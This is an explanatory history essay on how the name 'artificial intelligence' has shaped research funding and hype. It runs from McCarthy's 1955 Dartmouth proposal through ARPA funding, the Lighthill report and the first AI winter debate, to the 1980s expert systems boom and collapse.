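# How the name "artificial intelligence" has shaped funding, hype and regulation

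## Where the term came from and what it refers to

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the name of a branch of computer science and, more loosely, of computer systems that do things people associate with human thought. The mathematician John McCarthy and three colleagues used the phrase in a 1955 funding proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. It has since become a label for products and companies as well as research, and legislators have written it into statutes. The technology it refers to has changed almost completely over the same seventy years, so it is difficult to tell whether a grant, a jump in a share price or a new law was a response to the technology or to the name.

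### The Dartmouth proposal

McCarthy came to Dartmouth in February 1955. His co-applicants were Marvin Minsky of Harvard, who had built a machine that simulated learning by nerve cells; Nathaniel Rochester of IBM; and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, the founder of information theory. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* is dated 31 August 1955. In it, the four proposed that ten men work for two months on the conjecture that people can describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Their seven topics had little in common except this aim, and included the use of language, networks of artificial neurons, how to measure the work a calculation takes, machines that improve themselves, and the role of randomness in creative thinking.

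The applicants asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500. Robert Morison, the Foundation's director of biological and medical research, offered $7,500 for five weeks. In his letter of 30 November 1955, part of which the Rockefeller Archive Center has published, Morison described the field as "mathematical models for thought", said that it was still hard to grasp clearly, and called the grant a "modest gamble". The published part does not contain the phrase "artificial intelligence". The Foundation had also funded related work in the 1940s under another name, Norbert Wiener's cybernetics. Little of this suggests that the new name won the applicants money they would not otherwise have received.

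John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a 1956 conference, according to the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2012). Many accounts date the term to 1956 because the conference met that summer and later became the field's accepted founding event. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence* (1994) gives the year as 1956, though it cites the 1955 proposal. The Rockefeller Foundation, which funded the conference, also credits the term to the conference and to 1956 in *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR*.

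The phrase is older than the proposal. Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"* (2023) reports that the Oxford English Dictionary traces the term to the proposal, but the post also cites a 1792 book that uses the phrase to mean something like expert understanding. One reader of the post pointed to a 1951 science-fiction story about a robot with "an artificial intelligence equal to the human". McCarthy vaguely remembered having seen or heard the phrase somewhere, though nobody has shown that he knew this story. The applicants used the phrase without quotation marks or explanation, so they may have thought its meaning obvious.

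### The other names on offer

In 1955 cybernetics was the best known of the alternatives. Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had published a book of that title in 1948. Its central idea was feedback, in which a system senses the result of its action and corrects the next one, as a thermostat does. In a passage quoted in *On AI vs/as cybernetics*, the machine-learning researcher Michael I. Jordan ties Wiener's programme to statistics, pattern recognition, information theory and control theory. A field called cybernetics would have treated animals and machines as one subject, and control engineers would have had as good a claim to it as programmers.

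"Automata studies" was the cautious choice of name. An automaton is an abstract machine that mathematicians define by its possible states and the rules for moving between them. Shannon and McCarthy were already collecting papers for a volume called *Automata Studies*, which appeared in 1956. Under this name, the work would have been a branch of mathematics that produced theorems, and nobody would have had to claim that a machine was intelligent.

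Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who worked at the RAND Corporation and what is now Carnegie Mellon University, preferred "complex information processing". They had the strongest results of the period with the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems by searching a tree of possible steps and cutting off branches that looked unpromising. Their phrase describes what such a program does and leaves open whether it thinks. They also used "simulation of cognitive processes", which is a stronger claim because a program that solved a problem in an inhuman way would not meet it. In a note reproduced in Man Without Qualities' *Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Simon disclaimed responsibility for "artificial intelligence" and wrongly thought that someone at MIT had coined it. But he also saw a problem with his own wording, because dictionaries also define "simulate" as "counterfeit". He expected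 McCarthy's phrase to be easier to cleanse than to get rid of.

Edmund Berkeley's popular book *Giant Brains* (1949) counted any computer as a thinking machine, including a kit with two light bulbs that readers could build at home. The historian Thomas Haigh, in *Conjoined Twins* (2023), a column for Communications of the ACM, points out that McCarthy's group was more modest. They counted only certain activities that were hard to program as thought, such as learning or forming concepts, and excluded payroll calculations.

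### McCarthy's reasons

McCarthy explained his choice more than thirty years later, in two pieces. In the first, *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), he recalled that Shannon had wanted a modest title for the automata volume and had ruled out any phrase that suggested machine intelligence. McCarthy found many of the resulting submissions pedestrian. When he named the summer project, he wanted to "nail the flag to the mast", so that people would know its subject.

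McCarthy gave the other reason in a review of Brian Bloomfield's collection *The Question of Artificial Intelligence* (his draft file is dated July 1988). He wrote that one purpose of the name was to escape association with cybernetics. He thought its concentration on analog feedback was misguided, and he wanted to avoid having to either accept Wiener "as a guru" or argue with him. He added that the Dartmouth group had looked at human behaviour only for clues to effective ways of doing tasks, which made AI part of computer science rather than psychology.

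These are memories, and McCarthy warned in 1987 that he had consulted no documents. He recalled the request to the Foundation as $15,000, but it was $13,500. Documents from the time support what he said about Wiener better than what he said about cybernetics. After the workshop, the organisers circulated a list of people interested in "the artificial intelligence problem". It omits Wiener but includes Ross Ashby and Warren McCulloch, both leading figures in cybernetics. The proposal credits McCulloch's work on neuron nets, and Shannon offered to study brain models. The Dartmouth project included much of the subject matter of cybernetics under the new name.

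Neither of McCarthy's reasons concerns the funder. But the linguist Emily Bender (2026), in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, calls the phrase a marketing term from its first use, saying the applicants needed a name that would unite their diverse problems and appeal to the Foundation. This is a reasonable inference because the phrase first appears in a grant application, but by McCarthy's own account he was thinking at least as much about his fellow researchers. In the 1988 review, he complained that scholars neglected old proposals and the memoranda in which agencies justified their grants, and he advised anyone curious about the $7,500 to ask the Foundation. Morison's letter partly answers that question, showing that the funder was interested but unsure what the subject was.

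### A goal rather than a technique

"Artificial intelligence" refers to something people hoped to achieve, whereas "cybernetics" and "automata studies" each referred to a body of theory. Haigh calls the term "a description of a general goal" that left room for many approaches. McCarthy considered this a merit and wrote that people came to accept the importance of putting the long-term goal in the field's name. An early definition on the organisers' mailing list also describes a goal, which was to get a machine to behave "in ways that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". Whether a machine meets this definition depends partly on what people are willing to call intelligent, so the answer can change even if the machine does not.

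Three kinds of program show how much the name "artificial intelligence" can cover. A chess program looks ahead through possible moves, scores the positions they lead to and picks the move with the best prospects. An expert system, a kind of program that became popular in the 1980s, applies hand-written rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task, such as identifying a possible disease from symptoms and a test result. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books summarised the thinking behind such systems as the idea that a computer meant to intervene in some activity would do better with some knowledge of it. The third kind, the chatbot, has been built with two different techniques. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA (1966) followed simple rules for rearranging sentences, so that "You hate me" produced "What makes you think I hate you?". Present-day chatbots rely on machine learning, in which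 a program improves from data instead of following only rules written by people. Their developers train them on very large quantities of text.

Bender concludes from examples like these that the name has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Her own list ranges from protein-structure prediction to recommendation systems, and for automatic transcription she cites work from 1952, three years before the name existed. She also argues that the single label makes many separate products seem like one flexible machine. This second argument is somewhat weaker now that one large language model can translate, converse and write programs, but the first still holds for the label as a whole. Haigh, describing his book in *AI History Project*, likewise finds very little technical continuity in what people have called AI since the 1950s. But he also remembers being trained in it. From the 1960s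 to the 1980s, AI was an established part of computer science with its own courses, journals and textbooks, and students who enrolled in it knew roughly what to expect.

The term can also come to cover less, because people tend to stop calling a problem AI once computers can solve it. This is known as the "AI effect". Bertram Raphael, an AI researcher, had noticed something similar by 1971, when a colleague credited him with suggesting that AI was a collective name for the problems that "we do not yet know how to solve properly by computer" (quoted in a University at Buffalo collection of definitions). Haigh gives chess and route planning as examples. Now that a phone can beat a grandmaster, people have decided that chess does not require intelligence. Later theorem provers far outperformed the Logic Theorist, but their makers neither claimed that the programs mirrored human thought nor branded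 them as AI.

The tendency to stop calling solved problems AI has exceptions. Bender still lists chess programs under AI in 2026, and textbooks teach the search methods behind them. But when successes leave the category and unsolved problems stay in it, AI seems to have achieved less than the people working on it have.

Neural networks were on the Dartmouth agenda, but by the 1970s most prominent AI researchers favoured programs that manipulate symbols according to logical rules, and work on networks had become marginal. Haigh observes that the name now refers almost exclusively to neural networks. Jordan comments that Wiener's intellectual programme now dominates under McCarthy's terminology. A name tied to symbolic logic would probably not have survived this change.

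An AI winter is a period in which funding for work called AI, and confidence in it, fell sharply. One in Britain followed a critical report by the hydrodynamicist James Lighthill in 1973. Bender attributes these periods to researchers who had promised more than they could deliver, and notes that work on the practical problems continued, often without the AI label. An ambitious name may make it easier to overpromise, but the methods may also have disappointed whatever they were called. What the term covers is loosely defined, which makes it difficult to use in legislation, because a law has to specify which systems it applies to.

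### Separating the word from the technology

In his 1987 recollections, McCarthy offered early evidence that the name had mattered. When he and Minsky told Jerome Wiesner of MIT in the spring of 1958 that they wanted to start an artificial intelligence laboratory, Wiesner responded with enthusiasm rather than a blank stare. McCarthy credited the Dartmouth meeting, which had named the subject. But by 1958 several programs that had barely existed in 1955 were running, including the Logic Theorist and Arthur Samuel's checkers player, which learned from experience, so Wiesner might have been just as enthusiastic about a laboratory for "complex information processing".

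To find the effect of the name, one has to hold the technology fixed and vary the word. Let R(word, technology) stand for the response of a funder, an investor or a voter. History usually supplies a comparison between an older technology under some other name and a newer one under the name AI. That difference has two parts:

R(AI, new) − R(other, old) = [R(AI, new) − R(other, new)] + [R(other, new) − R(other, old)]

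The first bracket is the effect of the name and the second is the effect of the technology. They are hard to separate because in most cases nobody has observed R(other, new), the response to the new technology under a different name. Researchers can measure it in a survey by describing the same software to everyone, calling it "AI" for a randomly chosen half of the respondents and "a computer program" for the rest, and comparing the answers. Investors' response to a company that changes its name but not its business gives a rougher estimate, because other news may reach them in the same week.

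One pair of methods for finding the shortest route comes close to testing the effect of the name "artificial intelligence". In 1968 Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published A*, which came out of a project to steer a robot. All three became prominent in AI, and A* counts as a product of the field. Edsger Dijkstra had earlier devised a closely related method that had no connection with AI. The comparison is suggestive at best, since the researchers, their institutions and their purposes all differed.

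The results of even a clean comparison between "AI" and another word can be explained in two ways. People who see "AI" may picture a more capable system than the one in front of them, in which case the word has changed their beliefs about the technology. Or they may understand what the system does and simply like or dislike the word. Describing the software more fully helps distinguish these explanations. If the difference between the groups disappears once everyone knows how the system works, people were mostly relying on the word to guess what it does. The comparison word also matters, because testing "AI" against "cybernetics" is different from testing it against "statistics".

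Some effects of the name are too slow to test by experiment. Newell recalled that the researchers who worked on continuous systems, the heirs of cybernetics, ended up in electrical engineering departments, while the AI researchers went to computer science. If the name helped to sort them, it also had some influence on which students they taught and which machines they built. Over a few decades, it would have helped to shape the technology itself, which an experiment on the name would need to hold fixed.

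## Government research money and the loss of confidence, 1956 to 1979

The Rockefeller Foundation paid for one summer of AI research. For the next two decades, most of the money came from governments, above all from the US Department of Defense. By the early 1970s, some officials in Britain and the United States thought they had received too little in return. Many accounts now call the years from 1974 to 1980 the first AI winter.

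### How ARPA paid for AI laboratories

Military support was small at first. The Air Force paid for nearly all the work on the Logic Theorist. At MIT, Wiesner's military-funded laboratory gave McCarthy and Minsky a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine under a spoken agreement. Then in 1962 the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the Department of Defense, opened an Information Processing Techniques Office. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of federal support for computing, this office turned AI from a collection of small projects into a large field. The office built up laboratories at MIT, Carnegie and Stanford, and later at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which was developing a robot called Shakey.

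The office's first director, J. C. R. Licklider, did use the name, writing in 1964 that AI was central to ARPA's mission because it was a key to advanced command-and-control systems. But he applied the term loosely, to computer graphics as well as theorem proving. AI researchers also received much of their ARPA money through larger programmes. Project MAC at MIT, which developed ways for many people to share one computer, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI and set few specific objectives for that work.

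Personal connections counted for a good deal in ARPA funding. Haigh, in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), writes that the agency backed well-connected groups without competitive review or demands for particular results. Licklider had been on the MIT faculty and later returned to run Project MAC. His ARPA office also supported computer graphics, time-sharing and the work that led to the Internet, and researchers did not have to call any of these AI to get the money. Newell later recalled that ARPA had let researchers build up "excellence in information processing" as they thought best. "Information processing" was part of the office's name and close to the name that he and Simon had preferred for the field. ARPA's officers seem to have backed people they trusted and computing in general, and they would probably have paid for much the same work under another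 name.

The name mattered more after 1969, when Lawrence Roberts became director and gave AI its own programme and budget line. Officials now had to justify AI as such to the Department of Defense, the administration and Congress. The National Research Council reports that funding for Carnegie, MIT and Stanford did not fall much, but ARPA began to demand interim reports and more tangible results. AI had been hard to single out for criticism when it was part of Project MAC, and the separate budget line made this much easier.

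### Predictions

Haigh thinks the health of the field depended on persuading rich sponsors that spectacular success was close. The best-known prediction comes from an address that Simon wrote with Newell and gave on 14 November 1957 at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America. The address, published the following year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, provided it was allowed to compete (reproduced in a mailing-list post, *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*). Simon and Newell also expected that in a "visible future" machines would handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied" (quoted in Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020).

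People sometimes attribute the prediction to Simon alone, because he gave the speech, and date it to either 1957 or 1958. The correspondence in *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998) settles both points. William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist, asked about "your prediction", and Simon answered that "our" four predictions dated from the 1957 meeting. He considered them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, the year before, about thirty years after the deadline.

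When Simon and Newell made this prediction, they called their subject "heuristic problem solving" and presented it as the next advance in operations research, the mathematical study of planning and decisions. Writers usually list the prediction among the failed promises of AI, but researchers evidently did not need that grander name to overpromise. In 1960 Simon went further, writing that in much less than 25 years there would be the technical means of "substituting machines for any and all human functions in organizations". McCarthy bet £250 that chess programs would surpass an experienced amateur by 1978.

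Similar forecasts were still circulating in 1972. In his survey of the field for the British government's research council, Lighthill quotes letters from unnamed "able and respected scientists". They thought an all-purpose intelligence with as much knowledge as a human being was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000.

Haigh points out that people also made over-optimistic predictions about graphics and databases. Engineers eventually surpassed those predictions, whereas the AI methods of the period never delivered what Simon had promised. On this account, the loss of confidence was mostly due to the technology. Naming the field after its goal may also have contributed. The National Research Council notes that an objective such as a machine that thinks or learns makes it difficult to measure how well a project has done.

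ARPA's speech recognition project had numerical targets, but people still disagreed about whether it had succeeded. In 1971 Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years to Speech Understanding Research. He wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers, among them Newell and Licklider, proposed 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. A Carnegie program called HARPY came closest to the target and may have beaten it, but nobody had fully worked out the testing procedure at the start. Some ARPA managers decided that the programme had failed, and the agency dropped a planned second phase, although Licklider thought the programme had met its main objectives.

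### Machine translation loses its funding

Machine translation, a field with a much plainer name, had already lost its American funding after a damning review of its progress in 1966. The US military had paid for early work in the field. The review came from the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which was sponsored by the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency.

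The name "machine translation" describes a task and implies nothing about thought or intelligence, yet sponsors abandoned the field when its results disappointed them. A grand name was therefore not necessary for funding to collapse. The ALPAC report covered only machine translation, and ARPA's AI laboratories continued to grow after it appeared in 1966, so it does not convincingly explain what happened to AI in the United States in the 1970s.

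The failure of machine translation did harm AI's reputation in another way, because Lighthill counted translation as part of AI and called it the most notorious of the field's disappointments in automation. Roger Needham of the Cambridge Computer Laboratory, who replied to Lighthill in print, agreed that translation had failed as a technology. But he thought its researchers had received too little credit for their ideas. They had recognised early that a program must consider grammar and meaning together. AI researchers were now presenting this as their own recent insight, though Needham had first met the idea sixteen years before. Because the term "artificial intelligence" was so broad, critics could blame AI for the failures of neighbouring fields, and its supporters could claim some of those fields' discoveries.

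### The Lighthill report

In September 1971 Brian Flowers, chairman of Britain's Science Research Council, wrote to Lighthill, who had no background in AI, about surveying the field. The Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and the Edinburgh group, which included Donald Michie's Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception, was pressing for an American computer. Lighthill worked on the survey for 39 days and charged £491.40.

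Lighthill presented his report as an independent, personal view. The historian Jon Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, uses archival papers to show that the Council had given him a preliminary steer. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) describes the steer as quite strong and mentions the Council's concern about costs. Haigh goes further and says the Council wanted a justification for withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Agar also finds a motive in Lighthill's career, since Lighthill had always believed that the best research stayed close to practical problems.

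The Council printed Lighthill's survey with four replies. In the resulting volume, the *Lighthill Report* (1973), Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues disagree mainly about whether AI is a single subject. Lighthill sorted the research by its long-term purpose and gave each kind a letter.

Category A stood for advanced automation, work meant to replace people with machines for a particular purpose. Lighthill's examples included reading handwriting, assembling products, proving theorems and working out chemical structures. Such work had to compete with ordinary engineering. A conventional automatic landing system, for instance, already performed better than human pilots, and the authorities had demanded evidence that it would fail less than once in ten million landings. He found some respectable achievements in this category, mostly where programmers had built in detailed knowledge of one problem.

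Category C stood for computer-based research on the central nervous system, in which scientists build models of parts or functions of the brain, such as the cerebellum or visual memory, and compare the models' behaviour with experimental data. Lighthill was again disappointed by the pace but approved of the aim.

These two kinds of work had little to do with each other. The first was closest to control engineering and general computer science, and the second to neurobiology and psychology. Lighthill wrote that if AI had consisted only of these two, a research council could have treated them entirely separately, both in funding and in the organisation of departments. The case for a coherent field therefore depended on whether a third kind of research joined them and was worth funding.

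He called this category B, for "bridge" and "building robots". He used "robot" to mean any device that imitates human functions without doing useful work in a person's place, so the category included programs that played chess or talked about coloured blocks. Lighthill judged that this work was failing as a bridge. Robots needed enormous amounts of computer time to tell simple objects apart. General problem-solving programs performed poorly on actual problems. The best chess programs played at the level of English county club players, and their skill came mainly from a scoring formula in which programmers had stored human knowledge of the game.

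Lighthill's general explanation was the "combinatorial explosion". A program with *n* options at each of *r* steps faces *n*<sup>*r*</sup> possible paths. Thirty options at each of six steps give 729 million paths, and two more steps multiply that by 900. Programmers could narrow the search with heuristics, or rules of thumb about where to look, but these depended on what people knew about a particular subject. Lighthill concluded that success would remain confined to narrow domains and that a general-purpose program was as remote as ever.

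Terry Winograd's program at MIT was a recent success that was hard to fit into this account. It followed English instructions for moving blocks on an imaginary table and answered questions about what it had done. Lighthill praised it highly but thought its main value lay in the study of human language, which put it in category C. He expected AI to split over the next 25 years as each part moved closer to its applications, and wrote that this would "rupture the always fragile unity of the general concept of AI research".

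The central argument was about whether the name referred to one field. Lighthill objected to the claim that something called AI connected automation and brain science, not to the work he could place under either. His evidence about robots and chess concerned the technology, but his categories made the conclusion easier to reach. Research belonged to the bridge category only while it had no practical use and shed no light on the brain, so a success there could be moved to another category, as Winograd's program was.

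### The replies

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, kept the letter B but said it should stand for "basic". He thought this research had its own aim of finding general principles behind intelligent behaviour, whether or not a machine was useful or worked like a brain. He also argued that most of the important ideas had passed from this central area to the other two. But he wrote that much British AI research was about seven years behind the American laboratories, and that the country had too few first-class researchers to make good use of £1 million immediately.

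Michie made the same point about a common subject with an analogy to wind tunnels. Aerodynamics connects aeronautical engineering with the study of birds, and wind tunnels are only equipment for testing its theories. Robots, he argued, were equipment for testing a theory of intelligence that was still primitive. He also complained that Lighthill had read the leading American researchers without asking for their opinions. But Agar found an awkward precedent in Michie's own earlier report to the Council, which had drawn computing research as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, research on the nervous system at the other, and a question mark on the bridge between them. Lighthill's map is so similar that Agar believes he took it from Michie's, directly or indirectly.

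In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy objected that Lighthill's three categories left out AI's main scientific activity, which he described as the study of information and problem solving, independent of applications and living brains. Playing chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead, whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. He added that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. But he judged the field "only moderately successful", and conceded that some colleagues had published mistaken predictions and that many papers announced that a computer had done something new without explaining how.

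Two of the respondents thought the name itself was a problem. Needham, who broadly agreed with Lighthill, called it "a rather pernicious label to attach to a very mixed bunch of activities". He thought AI was too indefinite to have a policy about. He did not want the Council to favour everything that carried the label, or to cut it all, because this would penalise sound work. Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh proposed that the scientific part of the work should contribute to "cognitive science", a group of subjects that included linguistics, psychology and parts of mathematics and physiology.

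Needham's advice was perhaps the most practical. Someone who accepted Sutherland's case for basic research could still have judged each project on its merits, without first deciding whether AI was a field. At about the same time as Lighthill's unfavourable assessment of AI, the Council received a favourable one under another name. In 1972 its long-range computing panel recommended special encouragement for "machine intelligence", which according to Michie covered Lighthill's automation and robotics categories together. The panel consisted of computing professionals and Lighthill was an outsider, so the difference between their assessments does not show how much the choice of name mattered.

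### What happened to the money

An overview that accompanies the online edition of Lighthill and colleagues describes the loss of confidence in Britain as massive, extending to the Council itself, and estimates that it lasted almost a decade. Research continued, but the next attempt at a major national effort began only in September 1982, with a review that led to the government's Alvey programme.

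Edinburgh's troubles had local causes as well. James Fleck, a sociologist whom Agar cites, wrote that other departments there resented the AI researchers' publicity and light teaching duties. Lighthill insisted in a 1982 letter that the reorganisation after his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" while Michie moved to the sidelines. He was defending his own report, but a funder can turn against one laboratory or director without abandoning the subject.

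In the United States, Congress had passed the Mansfield Amendment before Lighthill began. Part of a defence law of 19 November 1969, it limited the Department of Defense to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to a specific military function. Haigh dates the restriction on ARPA to 1973, but the National Research Council cites the 1969 law by number. The amendment grew out of public concern during the Vietnam War about military influence on universities, and it applied to every science the Department supported. Several computing programmes moved to the National Science Foundation. ARPA's officers had to defend AI by its immediate military usefulness, and they would have had to do the same if its founders had called it automata studies.

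Lighthill's report may have added to the pressure. According to the National Research Council, it led the Department of Defense to set up a panel to assess ARPA's AI research. The panel raised some of the same doubts, and its work informed George Heilmeier, who later directed the agency. Money then moved out of robotics, which hurt SRI, and towards research with a definite mission. But Saul Amarel, a leading AI researcher, said the report "didn't affect this country". The amendment seems the better explanation for the general change in policy because it came first and had the force of law. It does not explain why robotics in particular, which Lighthill had criticised most sharply, lost money.

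### Was there a first AI winter?

On the standard account, Lighthill's report ended British support for AI and encouraged American sponsors to ask harder questions, and the field shrank until about 1980. Haigh disputes this, citing the membership of SIGART, the AI special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). SIGART had 1,241 members when the report came out in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By the middle of 1978 it had 3,500, having grown by about 23 per cent a year through what should have been the worst of the winter. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART.

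Haigh also cites Google's database of printed books, in which the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common during the 1970s, while "cybernetics" and references to automata declined sharply. Use of "artificial intelligence" had stopped growing for a few years in the mid-1960s, when ARPA funding was generous. The phrase's popularity evidently did not follow the level of government support.

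Neither measure records spending. Joining a special interest group costs little, and researchers whose grants have ended may stay members for the newsletter. Haigh gives no funding figures, and he accepts that the few laboratories with large ARPA contracts may have suffered. He suggests that their experience dominates the histories because their members gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. Meanwhile, AI was spreading to many universities that had never had such contracts, and nearly 1,000 people registered for the field's international conference in 1977.

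Britain after 1973 comes closest to an AI winter, if the term means a sharp fall in both money and confidence, although the evidence there is better for confidence than for money. In the United States, sponsors tightened their conditions and moved money between projects, while the number of people interested in AI kept rising. Haigh's next column places the real AI winter later, after the collapse of a government-funded boom in expert systems during the 1980s.

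## Research under other names, from expert systems to machine learning

Between about 1975 and 2011, researchers did much of the work now called AI under other names. They adopted these names for different reasons, although writers often describe them all as rebranding. Some researchers renamed the same work because the old name had become an embarrassment. Others chose a name that promised less and built something more limited to match it. Still others belonged to separate groups with their own methods and conferences, and many of them had never called their work AI. Only the first case, in which the name changed but the work did not, is good evidence that the words "artificial intelligence" were doing harm.

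### Expert systems and the boom of the 1980s

"Expert system" became a popular name during a boom, so it was not originally a way to avoid association with discredited work. Its main promoter was Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's who started the Heuristic Programming Project at Stanford in the late 1960s. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a history of the rivalry between two schools of AI, quotes a 1967 lecture in which Feigenbaum told Newell and Simon that chess and logic were toy problems and that they should "get out into the real world". Feigenbaum's own programs took on the work of particular specialists. Dendral inferred the structure of chemical compounds from their formulas and mass-spectrometer readings, and Mycin diagnosed blood infections using about 600 rules.

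The method changed along with the name. Earlier programs had relied on general ways of reasoning and contained very little knowledge of any subject. An expert system stored a specialist's knowledge as a long list of rules, such as "if the patient has a fever, look for an infection", and a separate part of the program, the inference engine, chose which rules to apply. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialist, drafted rules, ran them on test cases, traced each mistake back through the rules that led to it, and asked the specialist what to change. The inference engine did not depend on the subject, so Feigenbaum's group could remove the medical rules from Mycin and use the remaining shell, called Emycin, for other subjects.

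According to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), people in the 1980s often promoted expert systems as a less controversial brand than AI. The name also implied a narrower claim, that the program would do one specialist's job, which a buyer could check. But large companies also used the older name. Xerox, Hewlett-Packard, Texas Instruments and Exxon all had AI groups by 1984.

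The best-known expert system was XCON, originally called R1, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). It turned a customer's order for a VAX computer into a list of parts that fitted together. The first version had 480 rules. XCON replaced a long process of review and testing and cut months from delivery times. DEC said XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

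Governments paid for much of the boom. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to develop a new kind of computer, including ways for people to use it in ordinary language. Feigenbaum warned Americans that Japan would overtake them in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles, and called for "a kind of space shuttle program" for knowledge systems. ARPA, by then renamed DARPA, started its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, who wrote a history of the initiative, put its extra spending at about $1 billion over ten years. DARPA promoted the initiative to Congress for its military applications and chose a self-driving vehicle as a test case. Britain launched the Alvey programme and the European Community launched ESPRIT.

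None of these programmes had "artificial intelligence" in its title. This is weak evidence that the name was avoided, because the programmes also funded computer chips and other hardware, and the US Army, Navy and Air Force were all setting up AI laboratories or consortia under that name at the time.

The boom also created a market for specialised hardware. Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., two companies that came out of MIT, sold expensive workstations with processors designed to run Lisp, the programming language that McCarthy developed in 1958 and that had become closely identified with AI research. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) examines both companies, among other firms.

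### The warning of 1984

Drew McDermott of Yale warned of an "AI winter" in 1984, while chairing a panel discussion at that year's American AI conference. He attributed the phrase to "some" who were already using it. McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues published the transcript as *The Dark Ages of AI* (1985). Popular accounts often credit the warning to Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky. Schank was a panellist and did predict trouble, but Minsky was not on the panel.

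Drew McDermott described a worst case, which he did not think likely, in which Strategic Computing collapsed, the Japanese project went nowhere, every start-up failed and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. Then, he said, "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else".

Schank explained how the failure might spread. Large companies were filling their AI groups with people who had read a book or two on AI. When these groups disappointed, company presidents would complain about AI to senior officials in the Department of Defense, and researchers who had nothing to do with the groups would lose their grants. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University argued that people had reduced AI to expert systems, expert systems to rules, and rules to Lisp, so that anyone who wrote a Lisp program thought they were doing AI. On both accounts, the shared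 name matters because funders would use it to decide whom to blame.

John McDermott disagreed. He thought that people who had expected too much would simply become better informed, as long as a reasonable share of the systems proved helpful. When an audience member asked for successful systems other than XCON, he named several but admitted that he did not know how much companies were using most of them.

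The clearest example of avoidance in the transcript comes from an unnamed employee of one of the fifty largest American companies, who had a group of four people. Schank said he would be more comfortable if the company called them "smart programmers" working on hard problems instead of an AI group. The employee replied that, to manage expectations, they were already moving from "expert systems" towards "knowledge systems", and added, "We're trying to drop the term 'AI.'" The new name was a euphemism, since the people and the work stayed the same, and the company adopted it while the boom was still under way. However, this is one person's account of one small group.

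"Knowledge-based system" was also a technical term for a program that stores knowledge explicitly and draws conclusions from it. The term didn't imply that the program performed as well as an expert, so it was a safer claim for suppliers than "expert system", though the rules and inference engines were the same.

### The collapse

Much of the worst case came true within a few years. At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle. It then moved its computing research towards high-performance numerical calculation, which was different work, not just a new name. Budget cuts contributed to this, and the speech recognition part of Strategic Computing had gone well.

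Companies that bought software to replace experts found that they had to hire new experts to maintain it. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Few other firms could afford this, especially as a shortage of AI specialists had driven up wages. Cardon and colleagues add that suppliers of expert systems also had to sell their customers expensive Lisp machines at a time when personal computers were becoming popular. Several promising AI companies went bankrupt.

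Donald Michie, whose Edinburgh department had been at the centre of the Lighthill affair, thought the usual way of building expert systems was at fault. Skilled people often cannot explain how they do their work, so interviewing them produces poor rules. In *Lighthill 17 years on* (1990), Michie reported that the profitable AI companies he knew instead used programs that worked out rules from records of experts' decisions. His main example was a system for Siemens with more than 30,000 rules, which he said nobody could have built by interview. Michie had long worked on machine learning, so he was not a neutral judge, but his explanation fits the maintenance problems at DEC.

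None of these causes has much to do with what people called the product. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold, disputed ideas, and start-ups with university connections brought them to market at about the same time. The difference was that customers could make databases work, so databases became a standard part of corporate computing and Oracle became one of the world's most successful companies.

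The decline of the two names also counts against the idea that researchers used "expert systems" to escape the stigma of "AI". At its peak in the late 1980s, "expert systems" was as common as "artificial intelligence" in Google's collection of printed books. Both phrases became much rarer in the 1990s, but "expert systems" declined faster. If researchers had used it to avoid the stigma, it should have lasted longer than the name it replaced.

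The shared name may still have spread the damage. Ted Senator observes in *Implications for AI Research* that commercial potential drives AI booms, but that the busts reduce research funding as well as investment. A computer vision researcher, for example, could have lost support because expert systems had failed, as Schank had feared. Support for AI did not fall everywhere, however. Haigh cites South Korea, where AI publications and funding rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

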